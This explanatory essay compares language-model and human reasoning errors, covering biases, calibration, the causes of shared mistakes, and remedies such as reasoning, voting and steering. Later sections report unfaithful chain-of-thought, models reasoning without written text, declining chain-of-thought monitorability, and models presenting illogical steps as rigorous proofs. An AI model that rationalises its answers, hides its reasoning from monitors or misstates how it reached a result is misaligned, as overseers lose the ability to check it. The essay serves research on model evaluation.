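A study that recorded only Jev's choices would have found almost no bias. In the original framing problem, the wording had a large effect on Jev's probabilities but rarely pushed the gamble above 50 percent. In the edited problem, the probabilities moved the opposite way, so it would be wrong to say that Jev shares the human framing effect. The shift in the original problem may partly reflect how often that problem appears in text alongside the usual human answers.

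These shifts matter because software often acts on the probability. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically when the probability is at least 80 percent and otherwise sends it to a person. A drop from 83 to 77 percent would send the request to a person, even though Jev's preferred option stays the same.

An irrelevant number also influenced Jev. The researchers described a shoplifting case, mentioned the sum of two dice, and asked for a sentence of three to nine months. When the dice totaled 9 instead of 3, Jev's average sentence rose by 0.3 months, from 6.25 to 6.55. In the human study that inspired the test, the same change raised legal professionals' sentences by 2.5 months. Jev's anchoring effect was in the same direction but about an eighth of the size, and its confidence in these judgments was low throughout.

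The order of the options had a much stronger effect in one test. Jev had to choose between removing one risk completely and reducing overall harm by more at the same cost. It chose the larger overall reduction in 99.6 percent of runs when that option came second and in 65.6 percent when it came first.

The researchers found little social bias in the one setting they tested. Across 25,000 price recommendations, they varied a car buyer's name, and in half the runs they also stated the buyer's ethnicity and gender. Within each condition, the groups' average prices differed by at most about $20, on a scale spanning $2,145.

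### Why good calibration does not protect a single answer

TypeSafe trains Jev to be calibrated, and these results do not rule out good calibration overall. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 97 percent confidence and gets 970 right. It is perfectly calibrated at that level. But 20 of its 30 mistakes might be on conjunction problems, which it always gets wrong. Anyone asking it a conjunction question would then get a wrong answer at 97 percent confidence every time. TypeSafe's documentation describes calibration as a property of groups of predictions that does not guarantee any individual answer.

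A coherence test checks whether a model's probabilities for related questions about a single case obey the rules of probability. A researcher can run the test without knowing the right answer. If a model puts the chance that the evidence supports a claim at 70 percent and the chance that it doesn't at 60 percent, at least one of the figures must be wrong.

Li and colleagues applied such tests to Jev with 160 texts, each of which had to fall under exactly one of three labels. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label applying and not applying differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation between runs would produce. Jev was still more coherent than Qwen3.8-27B, whose sums differed from 1 by 0.122 on average with written probabilities and by 0.293 with first-token probabilities.

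However, its errors grew with the number of options. When the researchers asked about each of the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average and exceeded 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. When they asked Jev to choose among the three labels in one question, the probabilities always added up to 1, because that format requires it. A calibration report based only on questions of the second kind would therefore not show the problem. The probability of a label differed by 0.09 on average between the two formats, enough to move a case across a threshold.

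People make a similar error. Support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probability, predicts that their estimates for two opposite possibilities will add up to about 1, and their estimates for three or more to more than 1. Jev's estimates fit that pattern. The theory also predicts that people will give a higher estimate when the alternatives are spelled out, as in "either B or C" instead of "not A", but Jev gave a slightly lower one.

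Coherence tests are least useful when a model is most confident, which is when protection against its errors matters most. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Their sum was off by 0.142 on average when Jev was unsure, but by only 0.018 when it was most confident. A model that gives 97 percent to a false statement and 3 percent to its negation passes this test perfectly.

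Delaunay's tests of seven open decision models show that a model can do well on ordinary questions but fail on a particular type. The smallest model, Laya, scored highest on an ordinary test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 96 percent correct. A second test included traps in which the conclusion repeats a clause of the first sentence. For example, "If the doctor resigned, the nurse left" does not imply that the doctor resigned. On the hardest group of these traps, Laya and the other model with under a billion parameters were right only 16 to 21 percent of the time. Their calibration error on the whole second test was about 0.18. The larger models avoided this failure.

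A model's answer can also depend on the other questions in the same request. Developers often put several questions about the same text into one request to save time. Combining questions had little effect on four of the seven models, but it changed 15 percent of Nimble-9B's multiple-choice answers and 14 percent of Clef-27B's yes-or-no answers. A calibration test that sends one question at a time does not measure this effect.

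Since decision models don't output reasons, a developer who doubts an answer may try to explain it by deleting words from the input and seeing how the probability changes. This is harder when the model's confidence is high. Delaunay describes a case where two clues both support an answer that has a probability of 0.989. Removing one clue takes away much of the evidence (the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8), but the probability drops only to 0.943, so each clue looks unimportant on its own.

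Explanations that add up the effects of individual words worked better with log-odds than with probabilities when either of two clues was enough, but worse when an answer needed both. On natural text, using log-odds brought no consistent benefit. In a typical case from one set of yes-or-no questions, these explanations accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in the model's probabilities and 33 percent of the variation in log-odds. A developer who relied on them to check a confident answer could easily miss the reason it was wrong.

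## Whether similar errors mean similar causes

When a person and a language model both answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, they may have reached that answer in the same way or in different ways. People often assume it was the same way. *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, calls current generative models "fast thinkers" that work like System 1, which leaves them open to the biases of human intuition.

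The case for this view usually starts from the errors and works back to the process:

1. Models and people give the same wrong answers.
2. Solvers that give the same wrong answers probably use the same kind of process.
3. Models therefore have something like human intuition.

If models and people make similar errors for similar reasons, researchers should be able to use fifty years of work on human error to predict where models will fail, and remedies that work on people should work on models too.

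### How far the errors match

Models and people make similar errors on only some tests. Older language models gave the same tempting wrong answers that people give, but on riddles people and models failed in opposite directions. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* also reports that people and models respond differently to strategic cues and have different biases.

The choice of tests also makes the match look closer than it is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out that many tasks have one right answer and many wrong ones, so any two accurate solvers will look alike. A test written for people also gives a model little chance to make mistakes that people don't make. McCoy and colleagues recommend first working out what a model's training should make difficult for it, then testing that, and only then comparing the results with human ones.

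The Wason selection task, the card puzzle that Lampinen and colleagues included in their study of belief and logic, shows how a match can come apart on closer inspection. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, a solver must turn over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 can break it. Lampinen and colleagues made people and models choose exactly two cards. Both did better when the rule described a realistic situation, so average scores alone would suggest a shared weakness. But people tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, D and 3. The large models were right more often, made that mistake less, and more often turned over a card like F, which the rule does not cover. (The models' errors looked more human under one alternative way of scoring them.)

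On the study's two other tasks, simple inferences and syllogisms, models resembled people in more than their average scores. The models were less confident on the problems that took people longer, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem and whether the model was right. The first premise is therefore partly true. The likeness has at least four possible explanations, and only some of them involve anything like intuition.

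### Copying human text

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote. If the text contains people's mistakes, a model that predicts it well will reproduce them and err in the same direction as people do. *CogBias* starts from this idea, which has the advantage of needing no assumptions about how the model works internally.

A model that copies its training text can give lure answers more often than people do. Suppose 55 percent of the answers in that text were 10 cents and 38 percent were 5 cents. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly and always gave the most probable answer would answer 10 cents every time. Hagendorff and colleagues had their models give the most probable answer, so the higher-than-human lure rates of the largest GPT-3 models aren't evidence against copying.

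Written text is a poor record of people's quick answers. People who write about the bat-and-ball problem usually explain why the quick answer, 10 cents, is wrong. A model would probably also find few written examples of people misjudging whether syllogisms are valid.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest a second route to belief bias. Most text describes the ordinary world, so a model predicts it better by expecting believable conclusions. The same habit helps people, because most of the situations they reason about are familiar. On this account, people and models both learned the bias from the same world, and a model could acquire it from text that contained no logical mistakes.

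Training a model on text with all the faulty reasoning removed could distinguish the two routes. The bias should disappear if models get it by copying people's errors, but remain if they get it by adapting to the world that the text describes.

### Favouring frequent answers

McCoy and colleagues attribute many errors to the models' training task, which is predicting the next word of internet text. They predicted that models would do better on tasks and answers common in such text, even where frequency should make no difference.

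Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode but is more than 100 times rarer. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

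The wrong answer is fluent English, and Bayes' rule suggests why:

P(sentence | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first term on the right measures how well a sentence fits the cipher text, and the second measures how common such a sentence is. Only one sentence fits exactly, so the second term shouldn't affect the answer. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give several sentences some chance of fitting. If the correct sentence fits 10 times better than a rival that is 50 times more common, the rival comes out 5 times more probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it carried out this calculation.

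They asked GPT-4 for direct answers in most of their experiments, and its accuracy varied as predicted:

| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Give a public figure's birthday | How often text mentions the person | 99% | 23% |

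If the causes differ, models should also make errors where people feel no temptation to make them. Counting is an example. GPT-4 correctly counted a list of 30 letters but also answered 30 for a list of 29, and 29 appears much less often in text than 30. Models were also better at counting to 100 than to 59. A person might lose count in a long list, but would be unlikely to do better because the total was a round number.

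This explanation works well for altered riddles and five-legged dogs, where the wrong answer is the usual one. It explains the conjunction fallacy less well, because it is unclear why "feminist bank teller" would be more frequent than "bank teller".

Training for reasoning weakens the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely. Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order seemed as easy for it as ordinary sorting, except when all the words began with *i*. It scored almost 100 percent on acronyms whether it had to use the first or the second letters of the words, but it generated far more reasoning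 tokens for the second, rarer kind. A model can therefore overcome its tendency to give frequent answers by doing more work, much as people are thought to overcome an intuition, although the tendency has a different origin.

### Instruction tuning and human preferences

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers train it further. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good responses. Developers may then reward it for responses that people prefer. Since people write the examples and judge the responses, either step could add human biases.

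Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this in *Instructed to Bias*. One of their tests measured the certainty effect, which is people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When both options are gambles, a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000, the preference for the smaller prize tends to disappear. The score is a difference between two such questions:

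bias score = share choosing $3,000 when it is certain − share choosing $3,000 when it is a gamble

A second test measured belief bias by how much more often a model correctly rejected invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions than invalid arguments made of nonsense words.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Certainty effect | Belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci | None | 0.00 | 0.04 |
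| GPT-3 davinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | Instructions and human preferences | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Every score rose with further training, though the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. But a score near zero may only mean that a model did not follow the question. In a third test, the original davinci chose whichever option came last almost every time, so the content of the options could hardly bias its answers. When the researchers showed the untuned Mistral some examples of the answer format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. Mistral had apparently picked up that bias in pretraining and needed only examples of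 the format to show it. But the other untuned models' scores stayed low even with examples. Lampinen and colleagues found no consistent difference in belief bias between tuned and untuned models.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a method they call cross-tuning to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning. They trained each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. If the biases come from the instruction data, models trained on the same data should have similar scores, whereas biases from pretraining should produce similar scores in models that began as the same pretrained model.

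Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. When the researchers grouped the models by the pretrained model they were built from, models in different groups were about 12 percent further apart on average than models in the same group. When they grouped the models by instruction data, the difference was only about 4 percent. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers.

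Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Their results support a larger role for pretraining than for instructions, but the conclusion overstates how much pretraining explains. On a standard measure of how distinct groups are, where 1 means tight and well separated and 0 means no separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instructions scored 0.03, so most of the variation followed neither. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in the text they learned from, so the result does not show that the text was responsible.

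The instructions used for tuning still matter. On one version of the belief bias test, the pretrained T5 and OLMo models both scored close to zero. After each was tuned on its original instructions, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32, a bias in the opposite direction to people's. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most versions of each model kept that model's original direction of bias. Tuning seems to have brought out tendencies the models already had.

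Cross-tuning did not test the effect of training on human preferences, since both datasets contained only instructions and responses. The main evidence on preference training is that the certainty effect rose from 0.24 in davinci-002 to 0.67 in davinci-003, but the two models may have differed in other ways. A proper test would be to give several pretrained models the same preference training. If preferences are the source of the biases, the models' biases should become stronger and more alike.

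### Limited computation

People and models might also err alike because neither can compute everything. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) developed this idea for people in *Resource-Rational Analysis*. They judge a way of thinking by its results after subtracting what it costs to use:

value = expected benefit of the answers − cost of the time and effort

By this standard, a quick rule that is slightly wrong can be better than an exact method that takes too long. Anchoring is one of their examples. A person who adjusts an estimate from a starting number should stop when another step would take more effort than the likely improvement is worth. The estimate then stays too close to the starting number, as it did for the students given five seconds to estimate a long product. The wheel-of-fortune experiment fits the simplest version of this account less well, since paying people for accuracy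 should have made further adjustment worthwhile.

A network that must answer in one pass also has a fixed amount of computation, so on a long enough calculation it can do no better than a shortcut. Of the four explanations, this is the only one under which models and people would share something that deserves to be called a need for intuition. If it is correct, errors should grow as a question demands more computation than the solver has available, and shrink when the solver gets more. Shortcuts should also appear in networks that have never seen human writing.

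Both predictions have some support. Doing the arithmetic first nearly eliminated models' errors on Jhang's base-rate problems, and image networks trained on labelled photographs relied on texture, a shortcut that people do not take. Limited computation explains why a system needs shortcuts, but not which ones it will use. Griffiths, one of McCoy's co-authors, has argued elsewhere that human intelligence is shaped by limits on time, computation and communication that machines do not share to the same degree. For example, a language model learns from more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

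A single forward pass can also do more computation than the classic lure problems require. GPT-4 got most of them right without writing out its reasoning, so earlier models probably answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem because of what they had learned, rather than because of a hard limit on what one pass can compute.

### What happens inside the models

Researchers can test the second premise more directly by looking inside a model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" in a single pass. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity during a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far this shifted the probabilities of the two answers. If replacing a component's activity shifts them a lot, that component must help produce the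 answer.

In Llama 3 8B, the components that mattered for arithmetic together accounted for 96 percent of the performance. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded when one of the two numbers being added or subtracted fell within a particular range. If the answer was 158, many neurons each raised its probability slightly, and together they made it the most likely number, although no single neuron computed it.

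Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which differs from both the column method that children learn and a memorised table of sums. They matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to such a pattern, although an overlap of only 60 percent counted as a match. They identified the relevant components using only sums of small whole numbers that the models answered correctly.

The finding supports half of the comparison with intuition, because the model reaches its answer through many quick associations without following a procedure. It also undermines the second premise. A person and Llama 3 can both answer 158, one by borrowing a ten and the other by adding up hundreds of small influences. Since such different processes can produce the same right answer, they may also produce the same wrong one. In one of McCoy's tests, GPT-4 multiplied 285 by 796 and got 226,960 instead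 of 226,860. The error could come from imprecise heuristics that got the size and last digits right but a middle digit wrong. A person could get the same number by making a mistake with a carry.

These heuristics also work on a different scale from the ones psychologists describe. Representativeness replaces a whole question with an easier one, whereas a neuron that makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely contributes to answering the original question.

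*CogBias* looked for biases in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers gave the models pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could tell the two apart 97.8 percent of the time. The researchers then pushed the activity away from the biased direction, which reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. For judgment biases, this also lowered Qwen's scores on other tests by up to 19 percentage points.

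The classifier may have detected only whether the prompt recommended the shortcut or warned against it, not the bias itself. Changing the activity is better evidence because it altered the answers. The study also reports that the directions in the two models were almost completely unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical. But the directions could look unrelated even if both models produced the bias in the same way, because separately trained networks have no reason to number their internal dimensions in the same order.

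### Whether human intuition fits the description

The argument also assumes that psychologists know what produces the human errors, and two lines of research complicate that picture.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected to treating heuristics mainly as a source of error. He argues that a heuristic can only be judged together with the setting in which people use it, an idea called ecological rationality. Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave a well-known example in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002). When American students were asked whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants, 62 percent correctly chose San Diego. Every student in a German group did, although they knew far less about the two cities. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and chose the name they recognised. This works because people hear more about large cities than small ones,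 and it would fail for a question where fame and size are unrelated.

Changing the setting can also remove an error. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) gave people problems like the one about the disease test. People reasoned correctly in 16 percent of cases when the problems used percentages and in 46 percent when they used counts of people. Gigerenzer argues that people learn about the world by meeting cases one at a time, and that counts preserve that form. If so, base-rate neglect is partly a reaction to an unfamiliar format. This does not justify every intuition, since more than half of the answers were still wrong with counts, and 10 cents is the wrong price for the ball in any setting. Tversky and Kahneman had also said that heuristics usually work, so part of the dispute is about emphasis.

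McCoy and colleagues make a similar point about models. They compare a model's preference for likely text to the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which helped when such food was scarce but does harm when it is plentiful. Favouring common answers helps a model predict internet text but leads it astray when it decodes a cipher. If the point holds for both people and models, each can be well adapted, but to different settings. They should then make the same errors where the statistics of text resemble those of everyday experience, and different errors where they don't.

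The psychologist Wim De Neys has challenged the other half of the standard account, in which System 1 proposes 10 cents and only System 2 can find 5. In the two-response method, people first answer under a tight deadline, often while holding a pattern in memory to limit deliberation, and then see the problem again with time to think. On the standard account, people who end up with the right answer should usually have started with the wrong one. In *The Smart System 1*, Bence Bago and De Neys (2019) found that many of those who solved the bat-and-ball problem had already given the right answer under pressure. Consistent with this, Franiatte and colleagues' participants got about a third of lure problems right on their first response.

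People who give the lure answer also seem to sense that something is wrong. In *Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity*, De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) report that people who answered 10 cents were less sure of it than of their answers to a version without the lure. This conflicts with the idea that substitution goes entirely unnoticed. De Neys now proposes that System 1 produces several competing intuitions, some logically sound, and that people start to deliberate when none is clearly strongest. Other psychologists dispute parts of this proposal, including how the mind would monitor its own uncertainty.

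If De Neys is right, fast thinking does not in itself cause the errors, and practice can turn a method that once took effort into an intuition. GPT-4's fast correct answers would then be as intuitive as GPT-3's fast wrong ones. Lampinen and colleagues draw a related conclusion from the card puzzle. A strong model gave heavily biased answers but became fairly accurate, even on abstract rules, when prompted to reason step by step. Since a single network showed both kinds of behaviour, seeing both in people does not prove that the mind contains two systems.

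### What a shared cause would predict

A shared cause could be a limit on computation or adaptation to the same world. Either would produce several results that copying human errors would not.

The most decisive experiment would change the training data. Lampinen and colleagues propose altering the text to see which features produce the biases, and training on about as much language as a person hears. If a model trained only on text without reasoning errors still showed belief bias, it could not have copied the bias. If the bias is an adaptation to the world, a model trained on text about an invented world where puddles are larger than seas should favour conclusions that are believable there, even though no human believes them.

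If the errors share a cause, they should also respond to the same conditions. Presenting base-rate problems as counts should help a weak model, as it helps people. Qwen3-8B did badly on Jhang's story problems, so it has plenty of room to show such an improvement. A model that gives a lure answer should also be less confident in it than in its answer to a matching control, like the people in De Neys's experiment. Jev's high confidence in its wrong conjunction answers does not look like doubt, but only a comparison with controls could show whether its confidence was lower on those problems. There is no particular reason to expect a model that had merely learned which wrong answer people give to pass either test.

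If models and people make similar errors for the same reason, they should also share errors that nobody has written about. If researchers found a new bias in models first and then in people, the models would be unlikely to have copied it, though they might still have generalised from similar mistakes in their training text.

Comparing the image models gives a rough version of the first experiment, because some learned from pictures with simple category labels and others from pictures with written descriptions. CLIP, which learned with written descriptions, made much more human-like errors than Noisy Student, which learned without them. Some of the likeness therefore seems to come from human language. But captions also indicate which parts of a scene matter to people, so CLIP may have learned to see more as people do without copying their mistakes.

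## Reducing errors by slower reasoning and automatic checks

In the standard account, people make intuitive errors when intuition suggests a wrong answer and they don't check it carefully enough. Remedies for fast models address one of these two faults. Some give the model more computation before it answers, and others add a verifier, a program or model that checks the answer afterwards.

### Turning reasoning on

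Written reasoning splits a hard calculation into several easy ones. The fairest way to measure the benefit is to compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with and without reasoning, on 1,171 problems from five tests of mathematics, science and general academic knowledge. Each version answered every problem eight times. Without reasoning, the models were wrong on most of their tries for an average of 37 percent of the problems, compared with 14 percent with reasoning.

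Those problems have answers that a solver can work out. Everyday judgments often give reasoning less to work on. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used 30 short management scenarios covering six biases, with five scenarios for each. Every scenario had a plain version and a version with a change that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number. The models chose from a list of 7 or 11 ordered options, ten times per version:

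bias score = (average option with the change − average option without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

In Kraishan's scoring, a positive score means a shift in the same direction as people's. Two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, were tested with reasoning on and off, and reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in either. The average size of GPT-5.1's shifts, ignoring direction, was 0.24 without reasoning and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

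Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans. It averaged 0.16 across the seven models in the study, or about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale, and more reasoning did not reduce it. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and five scenarios are too few to rule out chance.

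The models reasoned only briefly in this test. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but at that setting Claude averaged 620 and GPT-5.1 averaged 118. The scoring also ignores the direction of a shift, so it counts some defensible answers as bias. In the scenarios about loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, the models shifted strongly the other way. Kraishan notes that a solver maximising expected value would do the same. The anchoring result is therefore more convincing than the overall comparison.

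Reasoning can also introduce errors. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) sorted the wrong answers that models gave only in thinking mode and found that two of the most prominent causes were over-analysing the question and applying a rule where it did not belong. The reasoning model that rejected the possibility of permanently infertile rabbits made a similar error.

In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, models took reflection tests while simulating people with given profiles. Turning thinking off removed most of the lure answers from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the opposite of what the comparison with human intuition predicts. These models probably used their reasoning to work out what mistake the person would make. Not every model did this, since GPT-5.6 Sol gave one lure answer in 2,400 responses on the same task.

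### Reasoning that defends an answer already chosen

Written reasoning reduces errors only if it affects the answer. A model may instead produce its answer early and then generate an argument that supports it.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested whether models' step-by-step reasoning was faithful, using 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Each pair asked about the same two things in opposite orders, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, so one answer had to be yes and the other no. Fifteen models reasoned step by step through each question ten times.

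One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. It gave that answer in 198 of 200 runs. By the same argument, it should have said yes when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it said no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument could seem acceptable on its own, and the contradiction appears only when the two are compared.

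Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed the model's general lean towards yes or no on that type of question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
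| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Extended thinking cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total from about 89 pairs to 2. Raising the thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens slightly worsened the rate. On some questions that the model had declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, it made up reasons to answer yes or no under the higher one.

Reversing a question might also change which facts a model recalls, which would produce contradictions without any rationalising. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not ruled this out, but they could detect part of the lean towards yes or no in a model's internal activity before the reasoning began. The test only catches reasoning that justifies a lean towards yes or no, so the low rates for newer models don't show that rationalising has nearly vanished. A model that based its answers on a vague impression of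 the two places and then justified them would still pass, because its answers would be consistent.

People, like models, can give plausible explanations that leave out what really influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the rightmost pair and said they chose it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that position had mattered. A person usually explains a choice after making it, whereas a model writes its reasoning before its answer. That order makes the reasoning look like the cause of the answer, which it may not be.

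*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a way to test whether written reasoning affects a model's answer, by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer. If the answer has already stopped changing, the remaining sentences probably had no effect on it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models already strongly favoured an answer, they mostly gave the same one with and without written reasoning. If this also holds when the favoured answer is a lure, reasoning will help least against the strongest lures.

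### Reasoning that leaves no text

A reviewer can check a model's working only if the model writes it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make such checking possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

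One of these properties is that models have needed written steps to solve hard problems. According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to ordinary progress, because models that predict text better also reason better without writing.

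A model that can do 40 minutes of competition mathematics without writing anything should seldom need written steps for the bat-and-ball problem. But when it answers without them and gets an answer wrong, people have no working to inspect.

The written reasoning that remains may also be less informative. AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed, the test does not show how often they omit things in ordinary use.

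### Majority voting

Voting does not require anyone to read the reasoning. Software puts the same question to a model several times and takes the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. For a question with two possible answers, the chance that the vote is right depends on how often a single run is right:

| One run | Vote of 3 runs | Vote of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 92% |
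| 30% | 22% | 8% |

Voting therefore amplifies whichever answer is already most common, right or wrong, as it did with the 15 models that voted on Colombian law.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models less likely to answer correctly on most of the hard science problems in its test. The average score need not fall, because gains on other questions can outweigh small losses on the many that the models almost always get wrong. The paper also describes a study in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Sixty percent of their errors had a consistency of at least 0.8 across reworded versions of the question, so a vote across those versions would not have corrected them.

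Reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

match rate = number of matching pairs of wrong answers ÷ number of all pairs of wrong answers

If a model gets a problem wrong five times and four of those answers are the same, 6 of the 10 pairs of wrong answers match, for a rate of 0.6. On one mathematics test, the larger Qwen3 model's average rate rose from 0.30 without reasoning to 0.49 with it. The rate rose in all ten combinations of test and model size. Because reasoning also changed which problems the models got wrong, Althoubi repeated the analysis using only problems that a model had failed at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. Nine of these combinations had enough such problems, and the rate rose in all nine.

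Even so, voting was not clearly less useful for reasoning models. On that mathematics test, it achieved about a quarter of the available improvement for models with or without reasoning. The reasoning models' errors were more alike, but reasoning also left fewer problems for a vote to decide, which roughly offset that similarity.

Althoubi tried seven ways of giving confident answers more weight, on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. The weighting changed the winning answer only 1.5 percent of the time, and the new answer was right in 56 percent of those cases.

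### Feedback on each step

Developers can also train models to reason better. The simplest method is to reward a model for correct final answers, but this also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach them, as o1's did on some of the unpuzzles.

Arcuschin and colleagues found a related error on hard mathematics problems, where models sometimes reached a correct answer through an illogical step and presented the result as a rigorous proof. They counted a case only if the same model labeled the step illogical when asked about it separately, so the finding does not show how often rechecking would catch such errors.

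Step-level feedback uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Suppose a solution to the bat-and-ball problem starts with "the bat costs $1" and continues "so the ball costs 10 cents". The second step follows from the first, so the reward model should give the first step a low score, and training can then correct the mistake where it began. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI study, found that a reward model trained on individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions to mathematics problems than one trained on final answers.

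However, the model that scores each reasoning step is usually a fast model itself. Roitman lists process reward models among the System 1 models because they return a score directly, so they may overrate a step that merely resembles good mathematics. A solution can also fail without containing a bad step. For example, an argument for walking to a car wash might say that it is 50 metres away, that 50 metres takes less than a minute to walk, and that short trips are easier on foot. Each step is reasonable, but the argument leaves out the fact that the car has to be there.

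### Changing a model's internal activity

Another approach is to intervene while the model is answering. *CogBias* reduced biased answers by pushing a model's internal activity away from the direction associated with a mental shortcut.

The method is most interesting where a simple warning fails. Prompts meant to reduce bias worked very well against the tendency to pick the first option on a list. They had almost no effect on biases caused by how information is presented, and they lowered accuracy by 4.4 percent on judgment biases such as anchoring.

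Judgment biases were also the hardest to correct by changing the network's internal activity. They required a strong change in the early layers, while a gentle one in the middle layers worked for social biases and the first-option habit. The strong change caused the drop in Qwen2.5 72B's scores on other tests, but Llama 3.3 70B lost almost nothing, so this side effect depends heavily on the model.

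Even when it works, the method leaves about 70 percent of the biased answers in place. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as a service rarely give customers. And someone has to know about a bias before they can look for its direction.

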